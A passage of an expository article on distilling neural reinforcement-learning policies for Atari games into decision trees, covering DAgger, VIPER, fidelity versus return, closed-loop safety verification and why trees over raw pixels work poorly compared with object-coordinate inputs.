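# Distilling pixel-based policies into decision trees, and the perception bottleneck

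## Policies, decision trees and what closed-loop verification needs

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The agent can be a robot, a car or a program that plays a video game. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. The environment gives it a numerical reward after it acts, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Policies that act on camera images or game frames are usually neural networks, which are hard to check because their behaviour depends on a very large number of weights at once. Good test results therefore don't show what the network will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

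Policy distillation is one way around this. Researchers take a trained neural policy, the teacher, and fit a simpler model that reproduces its actions. The simpler model is often a decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that copy an opaque policy into a more readable one, and 17 of them use trees. Because a tree has a rigid structure, a computer can sometimes prove things about it that it can't prove about the teacher. The value of such a proof depends heavily on what the tree takes as input, as the video game Pong shows.

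### Two descriptions of the same game

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth across the screen. The agent controls one paddle and gets a reward of 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, so the return of a game lies between −21 and 21.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN), trained on Pong and six other Atari games using only the screen and the score. The emulator, a program that imitates the old console, produces colour frames of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues turned each frame grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four frames as the network's input, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers for every decision. They needed several frames because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. This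 kind of input is called a pixel observation. The emulator holds the game variables in memory, but the network had no access to them.

A symbolic state describes the same moment with a short list of named quantities. For Atari Pong, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses fewer than ten numbers, which give the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. For a toy version of the game with one paddle at the bottom of the screen, it needs only five numbers, which are the ball's position $(x, y)$, its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and the paddle's position $x_p$.

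The symbolic list is shorter than the frame stack, and each of its entries has a fixed meaning. In the toy game, the third number is always the ball's horizontal speed. The 3,000th number in the frame stack is the brightness of one pixel, which may show the ball now and the background a moment later.

### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. It starts at the root, follows the left or right branch depending on the result of each test, and ends at a leaf, which holds an action.

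Each test in an axis-aligned tree compares one input with a threshold, $x_i \le c$, while a test in an oblique tree can compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n \le c$. In Pong, for example, a sensible rule is to move the paddle up whenever the ball is above it. An oblique tree can express this with one test on $y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{paddle}}$. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, by testing the ball's height and the paddle's height separately against a series of thresholds. Halving the width of the steps roughly doubles the number of leaves.

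This problem also occurs in practice. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes control problems in which no axis-aligned tree came close to the teacher's return, even with many nodes. Oblique tests helped in some of them, but oblique trees with 64 nodes still fell short on the Atari game Tennis and on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Fitting oblique trees also takes more computing resources, because the procedure has far more candidate inputs to search, and in some environments it ran out of memory.

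### Copying the teacher: DAgger

The common approach is still to train a neural network first and then distill it into a tree, because trees are awkward to train by trial and error. Each test in a tree either passes or fails, so a small change in a threshold usually changes nothing, which leaves the gradient methods that train neural networks without a useful gradient. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright, Bastani and colleagues ran an earlier method that learns a tree directly. It reached a return of 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while a three-node tree copied from a neural network scored the full 200. Direct training has improved since then, and *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts from trees that a newer gradient-based method produced without a teacher.

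The obvious way to distil a policy is to record the teacher at work and fit a tree to its choices. With this method, called behaviour cloning, a mistake can take the copy to a state that the teacher would never have reached. The training data contain no examples for that state, so another mistake becomes likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect. Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy errs in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 100, which is the largest total penalty possible, so it guarantees nothing. In some problems the excess does grow quadratically with episode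 length.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the teacher's advice in the states that the student itself gets into. With a tree as the student it runs as follows:

1. Let the teacher play, record each state together with the teacher's action, and fit a first tree to these pairs.
2. Let the current tree play, and record the states it visits.
3. Query the teacher for its action in each of those states.
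4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The excess cost is now about $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states that the students visit, and $u$ is the largest increase in total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps. With $u = 1$, the example above gives an excess of 1 instead of 100. If one mistake ruins the whole episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

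Practical evidence supports this. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies, including axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and linear rules, to neural teachers. DAgger produced clearly better students than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### VIPER's change

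DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. In Pong, almost any movement will do while the ball travels away from the agent's paddle, but the wrong movement loses the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A small tree has few leaves, so they should be used for states where the choice of movement matters.

Bastani and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called VIPER. It uses two quantities that describe the teacher $\pi^*$. The action value $Q^{(\pi^*)}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the teacher chooses every action after that. The state value $V^{(\pi^*)}(s)$ is the return to expect if the teacher chooses from the start. Each recorded state gets the weight

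$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{(\pi^*)}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{(\pi^*)}(s,a),$$

which is how much the worst available action would cost. Before each refit, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected pairs, with probabilities proportional to these weights. States where the choice hardly matters mostly drop out, and critical states appear many times. CART, the standard algorithm for fitting trees, can then run unchanged. On Atari Pong the reweighting cut the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes to 769.

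A DQN already outputs a value for each action. Many other neural policies give only the probability of each action, and for those Bastani and colleagues substitute $\log \pi^*(s,a)$ for $Q$. DAgger's guarantee and the sharper one that Bastani and colleagues prove for the weighted loss both require a convex loss function. Trees don't have one, so neither guarantee covers VIPER, which is a heuristic modelled on the algorithms that have them.

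### The teacher and the tree can have different inputs

The DQN teacher for Atari Pong takes images as input, while the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from it takes the symbolic state. This works because training the tree uses only the teacher's label for each moment of play and, under VIPER, a weight.

At time $t$ the game yields a frame stack $o_t$ and, through another channel, a symbolic state $s_t$. The teacher receives $o_t$ and outputs an action $a_t$. The training set stores only the pair $(s_t, a_t)$, so the tree-fitting algorithm never uses the frames.

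A tree described as distilled from a pixel-based policy may therefore be unable to process pixels. Such a tree has learned which actions go with which positions and speeds, but not the teacher's ability to infer those positions and speeds from an image. A smaller problem arises if the teacher's choice depends on something in the image that the symbolic state omits. Two moments with identical $s_t$ can then have different labels, and no tree over $s_t$ can match both.

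### Fidelity and return

There are two natural ways to score a distilled policy. One is its return. The other is fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the teacher's action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) computes fidelity on a held-out set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$ of 20,000 examples:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\pi}(x) = \pi(x)\big],$$

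where $\hat{\pi}$ is the tree, $\pi$ is the teacher, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't.

Fidelity is easy to compute but a poor stand-in for return, as an example from Bastani and colleagues shows. A corridor has a reward of $T$ behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The teacher goes left and turns in at the door. One copy goes left everywhere, so it agrees with the teacher in every state along its path except at the door, which it walks past, and it collects nothing. Another copy goes right everywhere, disagrees with the teacher almost all the way, and collects nearly the full reward.

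In practice, too, how often a copy agrees with its teacher can be a poor guide to how well it performs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a logistic-regression copy that matched its teacher 82.9% of the time in the game MsPacman but played badly, and a decision tree that matched its teacher only 54.7% of the time in RoadRunner but outperformed it. Common situations can also dominate the agreement rate. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves agreed with its teacher in 78.3% of test states, but a single leaf covered 89.6% of the samples. Such a rate gives little information about the rare states, which are the ones that matter for safety.

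Return has the same weakness, because it is an average too. König and colleagues took six tree-based policies for cart-pole, all with near-maximal return, and tried to prove that each would keep the pole up and the cart within bounds for 200 steps, but they couldn't prove it for any of them. Some of the proofs may have failed because of the verifier's limits, since it ran out of memory in several cases. But they found actual episodes in which two of the trees fail, and one of those two failed from just 12 of $10^8$ sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about one chance in 8,000 of including a failure.

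### What closed-loop verification takes as input

Distillation by itself guarantees nothing about safety, however good the scores. A guarantee takes a separate proof about the controller and the system it steers, running together over time. This is closed-loop verification, and it has a short list of ingredients:

- an initial set $S_0$, which contains every state in which an episode may start;
- the dynamics $f$, a function that gives the next state from the current state and action;
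- the controller $\pi$, here the tree;
- an unsafe set $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ of states that must never occur;
- in most cases a horizon $n$, the number of steps the proof has to cover.

The claim to prove is that, with $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$,

$$\forall s_0 \in S_0 \;\; \forall t \le n: \; s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

In toy Pong, the unsafe set contains the states in which the ball is at the bottom of the screen and the paddle is not under it. Formally, this is $y = 0$ and either $x \le x_p - L$ or $x \ge x_p + L$, where $L$ is half the paddle's length.

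A tree fits into this scheme easily. Each test on the path from the root to a leaf contributes a linear inequality, so a leaf is a conjunction of linear inequalities with one action attached, such as "ball height at most 40, and paddle height above 50, and ball speed above 0: move down". The whole tree is a list of such rules. If the dynamics are also piecewise linear, so is the closed loop, and the safety claim becomes a formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". An SMT solver, which decides whether such a formula has a solution, can then search for a starting state that leads to the unsafe set. If none exists, the claim holds. Bastani and colleagues used this method to prove that a repaired tree never loses toy Pong.

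The long formula contains one copy of the controller for every time step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that this can make the problem intractable when the controller is a neural network. The alternative is reachability analysis, which works forward one step at a time. König and colleagues start from a box that contains all the initial states, cut it along the boundaries of the leaves, apply each leaf's single action to its piece, and repeat with the resulting boxes. The cuts are exact for an axis-aligned tree because they divide each box into smaller boxes. An oblique test would cut at an angle and require an approximation. The dynamics usually require one anyway, and the verifier then overestimates the reachable region. Verdicts of "unsafe" may therefore be false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is still a proof.

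Decision trees are easy to encode, but verifying them can take a lot of computation. Every cut produces more boxes, and over many steps they can multiply until memory runs out. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) shows that without a time limit the problem is undecidable even for very simple dynamics, so no algorithm can settle every case. With a time limit it is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such problems. The paper also notes that neural networks are easier to verify in one respect, because a network tends to give similar actions in similar states, which keeps the reachable region in one piece. A tree can switch actions abruptly at a threshold, which can split the region.

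### Where the inputs come from

The initial set, the dynamics, the unsafe set and the tree must all use the same variables. This is easy on cart-pole, because the simulator supplies exact numbers for the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. With a tree over pixels, the dynamics would have to predict the next image from the current one, and the unsafe set would have to be a set of images. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their Atari tree works only on symbolic states. They defend this as reasonable for safety-critical systems, partly because most verification tasks need a model of the dynamics over symbolic states anyway. Kohler and colleagues likewise switched to versions of the Atari games that supply the objects on the screen instead of the frames.

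Both choices are sensible for getting a proof or a readable policy, but they assume that correct positions and speeds are available at every step. A car or robot with a camera gets an image, so something has to work out the distance from that image before the tree can compare it with a threshold.

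## Why tests on single pixels make poor controllers

A tree could skip that step and test the pixels themselves, but it would make a poor controller. CART would accept the pixels as input, because a frame stack is a list of 28,224 numbers, and "pixel 3,000 is brighter than 120" has the same form as a test on the ball's height. However, a tree of pixel tests has to be huge to express even a simple rule, the usual learning algorithm has trouble finding useful tests among pixels, and it is very hard to define an unsafe state in terms of pixels.

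### Representation: counting leaves in a toy game

A simplified version of Pong, invented for this example, has a screen with $N = 64$ rows. The ball is a single lit pixel that can be anywhere in a field of $M = 64$ columns. The paddle is a single lit pixel that moves up and down in its own column beside the field. The correct action is "up" if the ball is in a higher row than the paddle, "down" if it is in a lower row, and "stay" if the rows are the same. The figures below come from arithmetic on this example, not from published results.

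Let $b$ be the ball's row and $p$ the paddle's row, numbered from the top. If the tree receives the difference $d = b - p$ as an input, it needs two tests, $d \le -1$ and $d \le 0$. It outputs "up" if both are true, "stay" if only the second is true, and "down" if neither is true. The tree has three leaves, however tall the screen is.

Suppose an axis-aligned tree receives $b$ and $p$ as separate inputs. It can find the paddle's row by repeated halving, which takes 6 tests for 64 rows, and then use two more tests to place the ball above, level with or below that row. Each paddle row needs three leaves, except the top and bottom rows, which need two because one of the actions can't occur there. The tree has $3N - 2 = 190$ leaves and a depth of 8, where depth is the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf.

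No exact axis-aligned tree has fewer than $3N - 2$ leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle of $(b, p)$ pairs. A rectangle that contains both $(i, i)$ and $(j, j)$ also contains $(i, j)$, where the paddle has to move, so each of the $N$ "stay" pairs needs its own leaf. By the same argument, each of the $N - 1$ pairs with the ball exactly one row above the paddle needs its own leaf, as does each of the $N - 1$ pairs with the ball one row below.

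With pixels as inputs, each test can only establish whether one particular pixel is lit. One way to build an exact tree is to work down the screen and do the following in each row:

1. Test the paddle's pixel in this row.
2. If it is lit, test the $M$ field pixels in the same row. If one of them is lit, the action is "stay". If none is, the ball must be lower, and the action is "down".
3. If the paddle's pixel is dark, test the same $M$ field pixels. If one of them is lit, the ball is above the paddle and the action is "up". If none is, continue with the next row.

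If the first $N - 1$ rows are all dark, both objects are in the last row and the action is "stay". Each of the first $N - 1$ rows adds $M$ leaves for "stay", one for "down" and $M$ for "up". The tree has $(N-1)(2M+1) + 1 = 2M(N-1) + N = 8{,}128$ leaves in total, and its longest path has $(M+1)(N-1) = 4{,}095$ tests.

| Input to the tree | Leaves | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two rows | 3 | 2 |
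| The two row numbers | 190 | 8 |
| Single pixels | 8,128 | 4,095 |

A better order of tests might give the pixel tree fewer leaves, but no order can make it shallow. When the paddle is in row 32, the tree has a path on which every ball pixel tested is dark. That path can end only when the same action is correct for every untested ball pixel. The largest such group is the 32 rows below the paddle, so the path must test at least 2,048 pixels, the number in the other 32 rows. Every exact tree therefore has a path of at least 2,048 tests, and at least 2,049 leaves.

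Larger objects reduce these numbers. A 4-by-4-pixel ball always covers one point on the grid formed by every fourth row and column, so 256 tests are enough to find it, instead of 4,096, and a few more determine its exact row. In real games, unlike the toy game, score digits, bricks and the opponent's paddle also light up pixels, so a lit pixel may not be the ball.

This argument applies to tests on single pixels, not to oblique tests that weight all 4,160 pixels. An oblique test could weight each field pixel by its row number and each pixel in the paddle's column by minus its row number. The weighted sum is exactly $b - p$, so two such tests would solve the toy game. But a test with 4,160 weights is already a small perception module, and it stops working when a second bright object enters the field and adds its own row number to the sum.

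### Data: what a tree learner can find among pixels

CART is a greedy algorithm. It adds one test at a time, each time picking the one that best separates the actions, without considering which tests could follow. This works well on coordinates. If all positions in the toy game are equally likely, a tree with no tests can be right in 49.2% of frames by always choosing "up". A single test of whether the ball is in the upper half of the screen raises this to 74.2%.

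The best first test on a single pixel checks the paddle's pixel in the top row, and it adds only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The best test on a ball pixel adds about 0.02 points, because each ball pixel is dark in 4,095 of every 4,096 frames. CART scores tests by the purity of the resulting groups rather than by accuracy, but the comparison comes out the same way. When thousands of candidate tests all have gains this small, chance patterns in the recorded games can easily decide which one CART picks.

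Pixel tests also generalise poorly. A tree that learns how to respond to the ball at row 20, column 7 learns nothing about the ball at row 20, column 8, so the training data need examples of both. Convolutional neural networks, the standard kind for images, avoid this by applying the same small filter at every position, but an ordinary decision tree has no equivalent. If the whole picture shifts one column sideways, as it might when the camera is knocked, the paddle leaves the only column where the tree tests for it. The exact pixel tree above then outputs "up" in nearly every frame, although $b$ and $p$ haven't changed.

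Adding differences between inputs helps when the inputs are coordinates, but it doesn't solve the problem for pixels. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives the tree the difference between every pair of inputs, so the number of differences grows with the square of the number of inputs. The method ran out of memory in Atari games with up to 200 object features, which make 19,900 pairs, and removing features that never change got round this. A stack of 28,224 pixels has about 398 million pairs, and at four bytes each, the differences for a single decision would take up 1.6 gigabytes. They would also be much less informative, because subtracting one pixel from another gives only the contrast between two fixed points on the screen, not a distance, as subtracting two objects' heights does.

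*Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) fitted trees to a neural network's estimates of how much better each action is than the state's average, in Flappy Bird and two Atari games. In Flappy Bird, CART produced 1,007 leaves on raw frames and 204 on object features from a second neural network, though the smaller tree fit slightly worse. Liu and colleagues then kept the object features but replaced CART's greedy choice of tests with a search that evaluates whole trees, and matched the raw tree's fit with 62 leaves. So both the raw input and the greedy algorithm contributed to the tree's size. They couldn't try the search on raw frames because it was computationally intractable.

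The results for Space Invaders and Assault were similar. CART on raw frames produced trees with 705 and 642 leaves, while the search on object features produced trees with 76 and 83 leaves that also fitted better. Liu and colleagues measured how well the trees predicted the network's values but didn't have them play, so they reported no returns. They also asked 12 reinforcement learning practitioners to interpret the results. Only four could tell what information the raw-pixel tree was using, while all 12 could identify the object features.

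### Specification: what an unsafe image would be

Even a good pixel tree would be hard to verify. The requirement that a car must not hit a pedestrian is one inequality over a symbolic state, which keeps the distance between them above some margin. For a pixel tree, the unsafe set would have to contain every image the camera could record during a collision, with any clothing, weather or viewing angle. Nobody knows how to write that set as a manageable list of inequalities. An image classifier could replace the list, but then the proof would depend on the classifier being right. Some collisions may not be visible, for example if the pedestrian is beside the car and outside the camera's view.

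The toy game's unsafe set is simple even in pixels. The agent loses the point if the ball is in the last column of the field and the paddle's pixel in the ball's row is dark. Expressing this takes 64 clauses, one per row. Describing which images can occur is harder. The 4,160 pixels allow $2^{4160}$ patterns of lit and dark, but the game can only produce 262,144 of them, one for each combination of ball and paddle positions. A solver that may choose any pattern can return a "counterexample" with three balls or no paddle. Requiring exactly one lit pixel in each region removes these false alarms, but no similar rule is known for photographs of a street.

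Closed-loop verification also needs a function $f$ that models the dynamics, and engineers rarely write dynamics in terms of pixels. A simple model of a car's motion takes a few equations over position, speed and steering angle. A model over images would have to predict everything the camera will see from the car's next position, including things now hidden behind a parked van. The current image and action don't determine the next image, so no such $f$ exists over single images. A neural network trained to predict video could take the place of $f$, but the proof would then hold only for the world as that network predicts it.

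### Trees and programs that do read the screen

A few researchers have nevertheless built trees and short programs that take in images. Kalra and Brown (2023) built the closest thing to a decision tree on Atari frames in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* Their tree is soft, so each inner node outputs a probability of going left instead of a yes or no. This let them train the whole tree with the gradient methods used for neural networks. The tree takes in the same kind of frame stack as a DQN, but outputs a reward rather than an action. They trained it on comparisons between pairs of recorded games, then trained an ordinary neural policy to maximise that reward.

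The nodes in Kalra and Brown's trees also combine many pixels instead of testing one. On simple images of handwritten digits, each node could compute one weighted sum over all the pixels. Trees with three such nodes led to policies that earned 95% to 98% of the best possible return in a small grid world, depending on how the trees were read out. Each of those images shows one digit in roughly the same place. For Atari, where objects move around, Kalra and Brown put a layer of 7 by 7 convolution filters inside every node.

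Kalra and Brown compared the trees on Atari games with T-REX, a deep network that learns rewards from the same kind of data. Each score is the average of the middle half of ten training runs. In Breakout, the best tree led to a score of 29.3, compared with 48.9 for T-REX. In Beam Rider, the scores were 94.9 and 254.9. Both tree scores come from blending the outputs of all the leaves. When the reward came only from the most probable leaf, the version a person can follow, the best scores fell to 16.6 and 64.1. Inspecting the trees revealed mistakes, such as a Breakout tree that rewarded the absence of bricks instead of the act of hitting one. Kalra and Brown did not prove any properties of the trees or the policies.

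Soft trees have also served as policies. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a neural policy for a Mario game into soft trees of fixed depth, in which every branching node acts as a filter on the input. According to Kalra and Brown, these trees played from low-dimensional inputs, not images.

Other researchers evolved programs without a teacher, by generating random variants of a policy, keeping those with the best scores and varying them again. Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, did this with teams of short programs. For each decision, every program in the first team computes a number from the screen data. The program with the highest number determines the next step, which is either a joystick action or a move to another team, where the process repeats. The result works somewhat like a tree, except that each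 branching depends on arithmetic over several inputs.

Kelly and Heywood also shrank the input. They divided each frame into a grid of 42 by 32 tiles, ignored half the pixels in each tile, and recorded which of eight colours appeared in the rest, leaving 1,344 numbers per frame. They tested the method on 20 games in which a DQN had failed to reach human level, a choice that favoured any method that differs from a DQN. The evolved programs beat the DQN in 15 of these games and a professional human tester in 7. In Battle Zone, the winning policy used only 11% of the screen data and ran 123 instructions per decision on average, while the Ms. Pac-Man policy used 83% and ran 1,036.

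*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) describes programs that receive every pixel of the screen, as three matrices of red, green and blue values. Each program combines at most 40 operations, many of which act on a whole matrix, such as taking its mean or standard deviation. In 8 of 61 games, the programs scored higher than every other artificial player in the comparison, and in one more they tied for the best score. They averaged 20 out of 21 in Pong, but only 13.2 in Breakout, where a human tester scored 31.8 and an improved DQN scored 368.9.

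The Pong score shows that a small program can play at least one game well from raw pixels, but a policy can also get a high Atari score without using the image. Wilson and colleagues found an early Centipede program that scored well by holding the joystick down and left and firing constantly, ignoring the screen completely. Their Kung-Fu Master program scored 57,400, more than twice the human tester's score, mostly by repeating a crouching punch. They also cite an earlier comparison of evolved neural networks on the same number of games, in which controllers with pixel input did best in 5 games and controllers given random noise instead of the screen did best in 7.

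Neither evolutionary project attempted a proof, and their programs would be harder to verify than a tree because they are not just lists of linear inequalities. Kelly and Heywood allow cosines, logarithms and exponentials, and Wilson and colleagues allow square roots and powers. Specifying which images are unsafe and predicting the next image would also remain problems.

Later work on tangled program graphs also started with images. Smith and Heywood (2018), in *Scaling Tangled Program Graphs to Visual Reinforcement Learning in ViZDoom*, applied the graphs to a first-person shooter. More recently, the method has moved to continuous control, where an action is a number, such as a motor's force, rather than a choice from a list. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) describes a version whose policies output several such numbers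 at once, and notes that deep networks do better than evolved programs as the number of actions grows.

*Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) describes an interpretable system that plays Breakout without giving its learner raw pixels. Hand-written vision code finds the ball and paddle and passes only their horizontal coordinates to the learner, which stores which sequences of states led to good results. The learner started from recorded games of a scripted player and continued to learn, averaging 839 of a possible 864 points in one set of 100 games. In earlier experiments on a simulated one-player ping-pong game with one ball and one paddle, also described in the paper, the same learner did equally well with the raw playing field as input, but it learned much more slowly and needed more computation.

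## Atari: trees that play from object coordinates

Most researchers who distil Atari policies into trees give the tree a list of object positions rather than frames. With this input, small trees match their teachers in several games but fall short in others, so pixel input can't be the only obstacle.

### Pong from eight numbers

The Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted with VIPER in 2018 is an early example. Their DQN teacher averaged the maximum return of 21 over 50 games. They call the tree's symbolic state 7-dimensional but list eight quantities, four for the ball and four for the player's paddle, with none for the opponent's paddle. They extracted these numbers from the raw images but don't explain how or report how accurate the numbers were.

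VIPER ran for 80 rounds, with 10 recorded games in each. To compare it with plain DAgger, Bastani and colleagues trained trees of various depths with both methods and looked for the smallest tree that reached a given return.

| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A return of 0 means that the tree wins as many points as it loses. VIPER reaches a return of 0 with 31 nodes and 20 with 127, but needs another 642 nodes to reach a perfect 21. Most of the perfect tree's nodes therefore handle situations that together make a difference of about one point per game.

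Bastani and colleagues could prove that a tree never loses at their toy version of Pong. They had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so for the Atari tree they could only check how far a state can shift before the tree changes its action.

### Reading object positions from memory

Eight hand-picked quantities are enough for Pong, but every other game needs its own list, and the values need a source. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of Atari environments that supply such lists automatically. For each object, they give a category such as "ball", a position, a width and height, and a colour.

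OCAtari can get the positions from the console's memory. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and the emulator lets other programs read all of them. However, nothing in the memory labels a particular byte as the ball's height, so Delfosse and colleagues had to decode each game:

1. They had people, random agents or DQNs play the game while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour.
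2. They looked for correlations between the properties of the tracked objects and each of the 128 bytes.
3. They changed individual bytes and watched what happened on the screen.
4. They wrote rules that turn the relevant bytes into screen coordinates.

Some of these rules only add a fixed offset, but others are more complicated. In River Raid, for example, the rules have to calculate some positions from an anchor point and an offset within a grid.

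Once the rules exist, OCAtari doesn't need the image, and reading the memory is about 50 times faster than tracking objects by colour. A tree that plays through OCAtari can't be misled by a badly read image. It may also receive information that the screen doesn't show, because the memory still holds the position of an object that is blinking or hidden behind another.

The coordinates are very good but not perfect. Delfosse and colleagues compared the memory method with the colour method and counted an object as correctly detected if the two methods placed its centre within 5 pixels of each other. They report the F1 score, which falls when the memory method lists objects that the colour method doesn't find or misses objects that it does find. The score was 94.3% for Pong, 99.3% for Tennis and 93.9% on average over seven games, well above the scores of two learned object detectors.

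Some of the disagreements are not errors in the memory method. For instance, the picture can freeze for a few frames after the player dies, while the memory still lists the objects. But 5 pixels is a loose tolerance for something as small as the ball in Pong.

Delfosse and colleagues also compared raw and symbolic inputs, but with neural networks instead of trees. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm whose networks output a probability for each action. In eight games, small PPO networks trained on the horizontal and vertical positions of the moving objects in the last two frames did at least as well as PPO networks that played from pixels. Object coordinates therefore contain enough information to match PPO's pixel-based play in those games, but the experiment didn't test whether a small tree can use that information.

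### Small oblique trees in eight games

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* addresses that question with a method called INTERPRETER. The researchers tested it on Asterix, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Tennis. They trained the PPO teachers on OCAtari's object coordinates, so neither the teacher nor the tree used pixels. This avoids the problem of a teacher reacting to something in the image that the tree's input omits.

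Each run fitted ten trees and added 10,000 steps of play to the training data before each fit. The trees can test single coordinates or the difference between any two. For example, subtracting an object's previous position from its current one gives its speed. INTERPRETER then converts the best tree into a short Python program of if-else statements.

With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers in six of the eight games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, trees with as few as 16 nodes beat the teacher. The paper describes the scores in the other two games as comparable to the teachers', but it also reports that no tree of 16 to 64 nodes matched the teacher at Tennis.

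These results are relative to the teacher, so they don't show that a tree plays well in absolute terms. One of the paper's Pong programs has only a few conditions and scores 15.5, which is impressive for its size but well below the 21 scored by VIPER's much larger tree.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game's rewards favour shooting enemies. The teacher learned to shoot and mostly ignored the divers, and so did the tree. The researchers then edited a 32-node program by adding one line at the top that sends the submarine up whenever a certain diver coordinate is above zero. The share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. They could make this repair because the program takes diver coordinates as input. A tree over pixels has no such input, so there would be no simple condition to add.

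### Where the results differ from VIPER's

Axis-aligned trees scored poorly in the INTERPRETER experiments, which seems to contradict the result of Bastani and colleagues, whose perfect Pong tree was axis-aligned. Tree size probably explains part of the difference, since INTERPRETER's main results are for trees of up to 64 nodes, and VIPER's own 31-node tree only broke even.

The inputs also differ. VIPER's tree received the ball's velocity directly, whereas OCAtari lists the current and previous positions, and an axis-aligned tree can only approximate the difference between them with a series of threshold tests on single coordinates. An axis-aligned tree may therefore be good enough if its inputs already include the quantities it needs. The INTERPRETER experiments also used a harder version of the games, which sometimes repeats the previous action at random.

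INTERPRETER ran out of memory on three games: Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Removing inputs that never change, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo, loses no information, because subtracting a constant from a coordinate only shifts the threshold. In Seaquest, this reduced the inputs from 172 to 54 and the number of possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. In Tennis, all 16 inputs vary, so there was nothing to remove. The researchers report a large gain in score from this step, but they had recorded the runs that crashed as random play, so part of the gain comes from avoiding crashes rather than learning better trees.

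The researchers also couldn't reproduce VIPER's advantage over DAgger. In Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same on average with and without VIPER's weighting of critical states. They suggest three possible reasons:

- Their teachers were PPO networks, so the weights had to come from action probabilities instead of action values.
- Their trees used oblique tests.
- They limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth.

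The tenfold reduction in nodes that Bastani and colleagues found in Pong may therefore depend on the teacher and the type of tree, so it may not hold elsewhere.

### A large study with a small Atari sample

Kohler and colleagues provide some evidence for the first of these explanations. Their Atari teachers were ready-made DQNs, which do output action values, and VIPER's weighting gave the best students on average. Even those students didn't match their teachers well on average.

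Only 400 of this study's roughly 40,000 policies were for Atari games. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, and 5,000 were for simulated robots. The 400 Atari policies cover four games and 15 types of student, or about seven policies for each combination. The students were linear rules, small neural networks, and axis-aligned and oblique trees with between 4 and 128 nodes. All the students received OCAtari's object lists.

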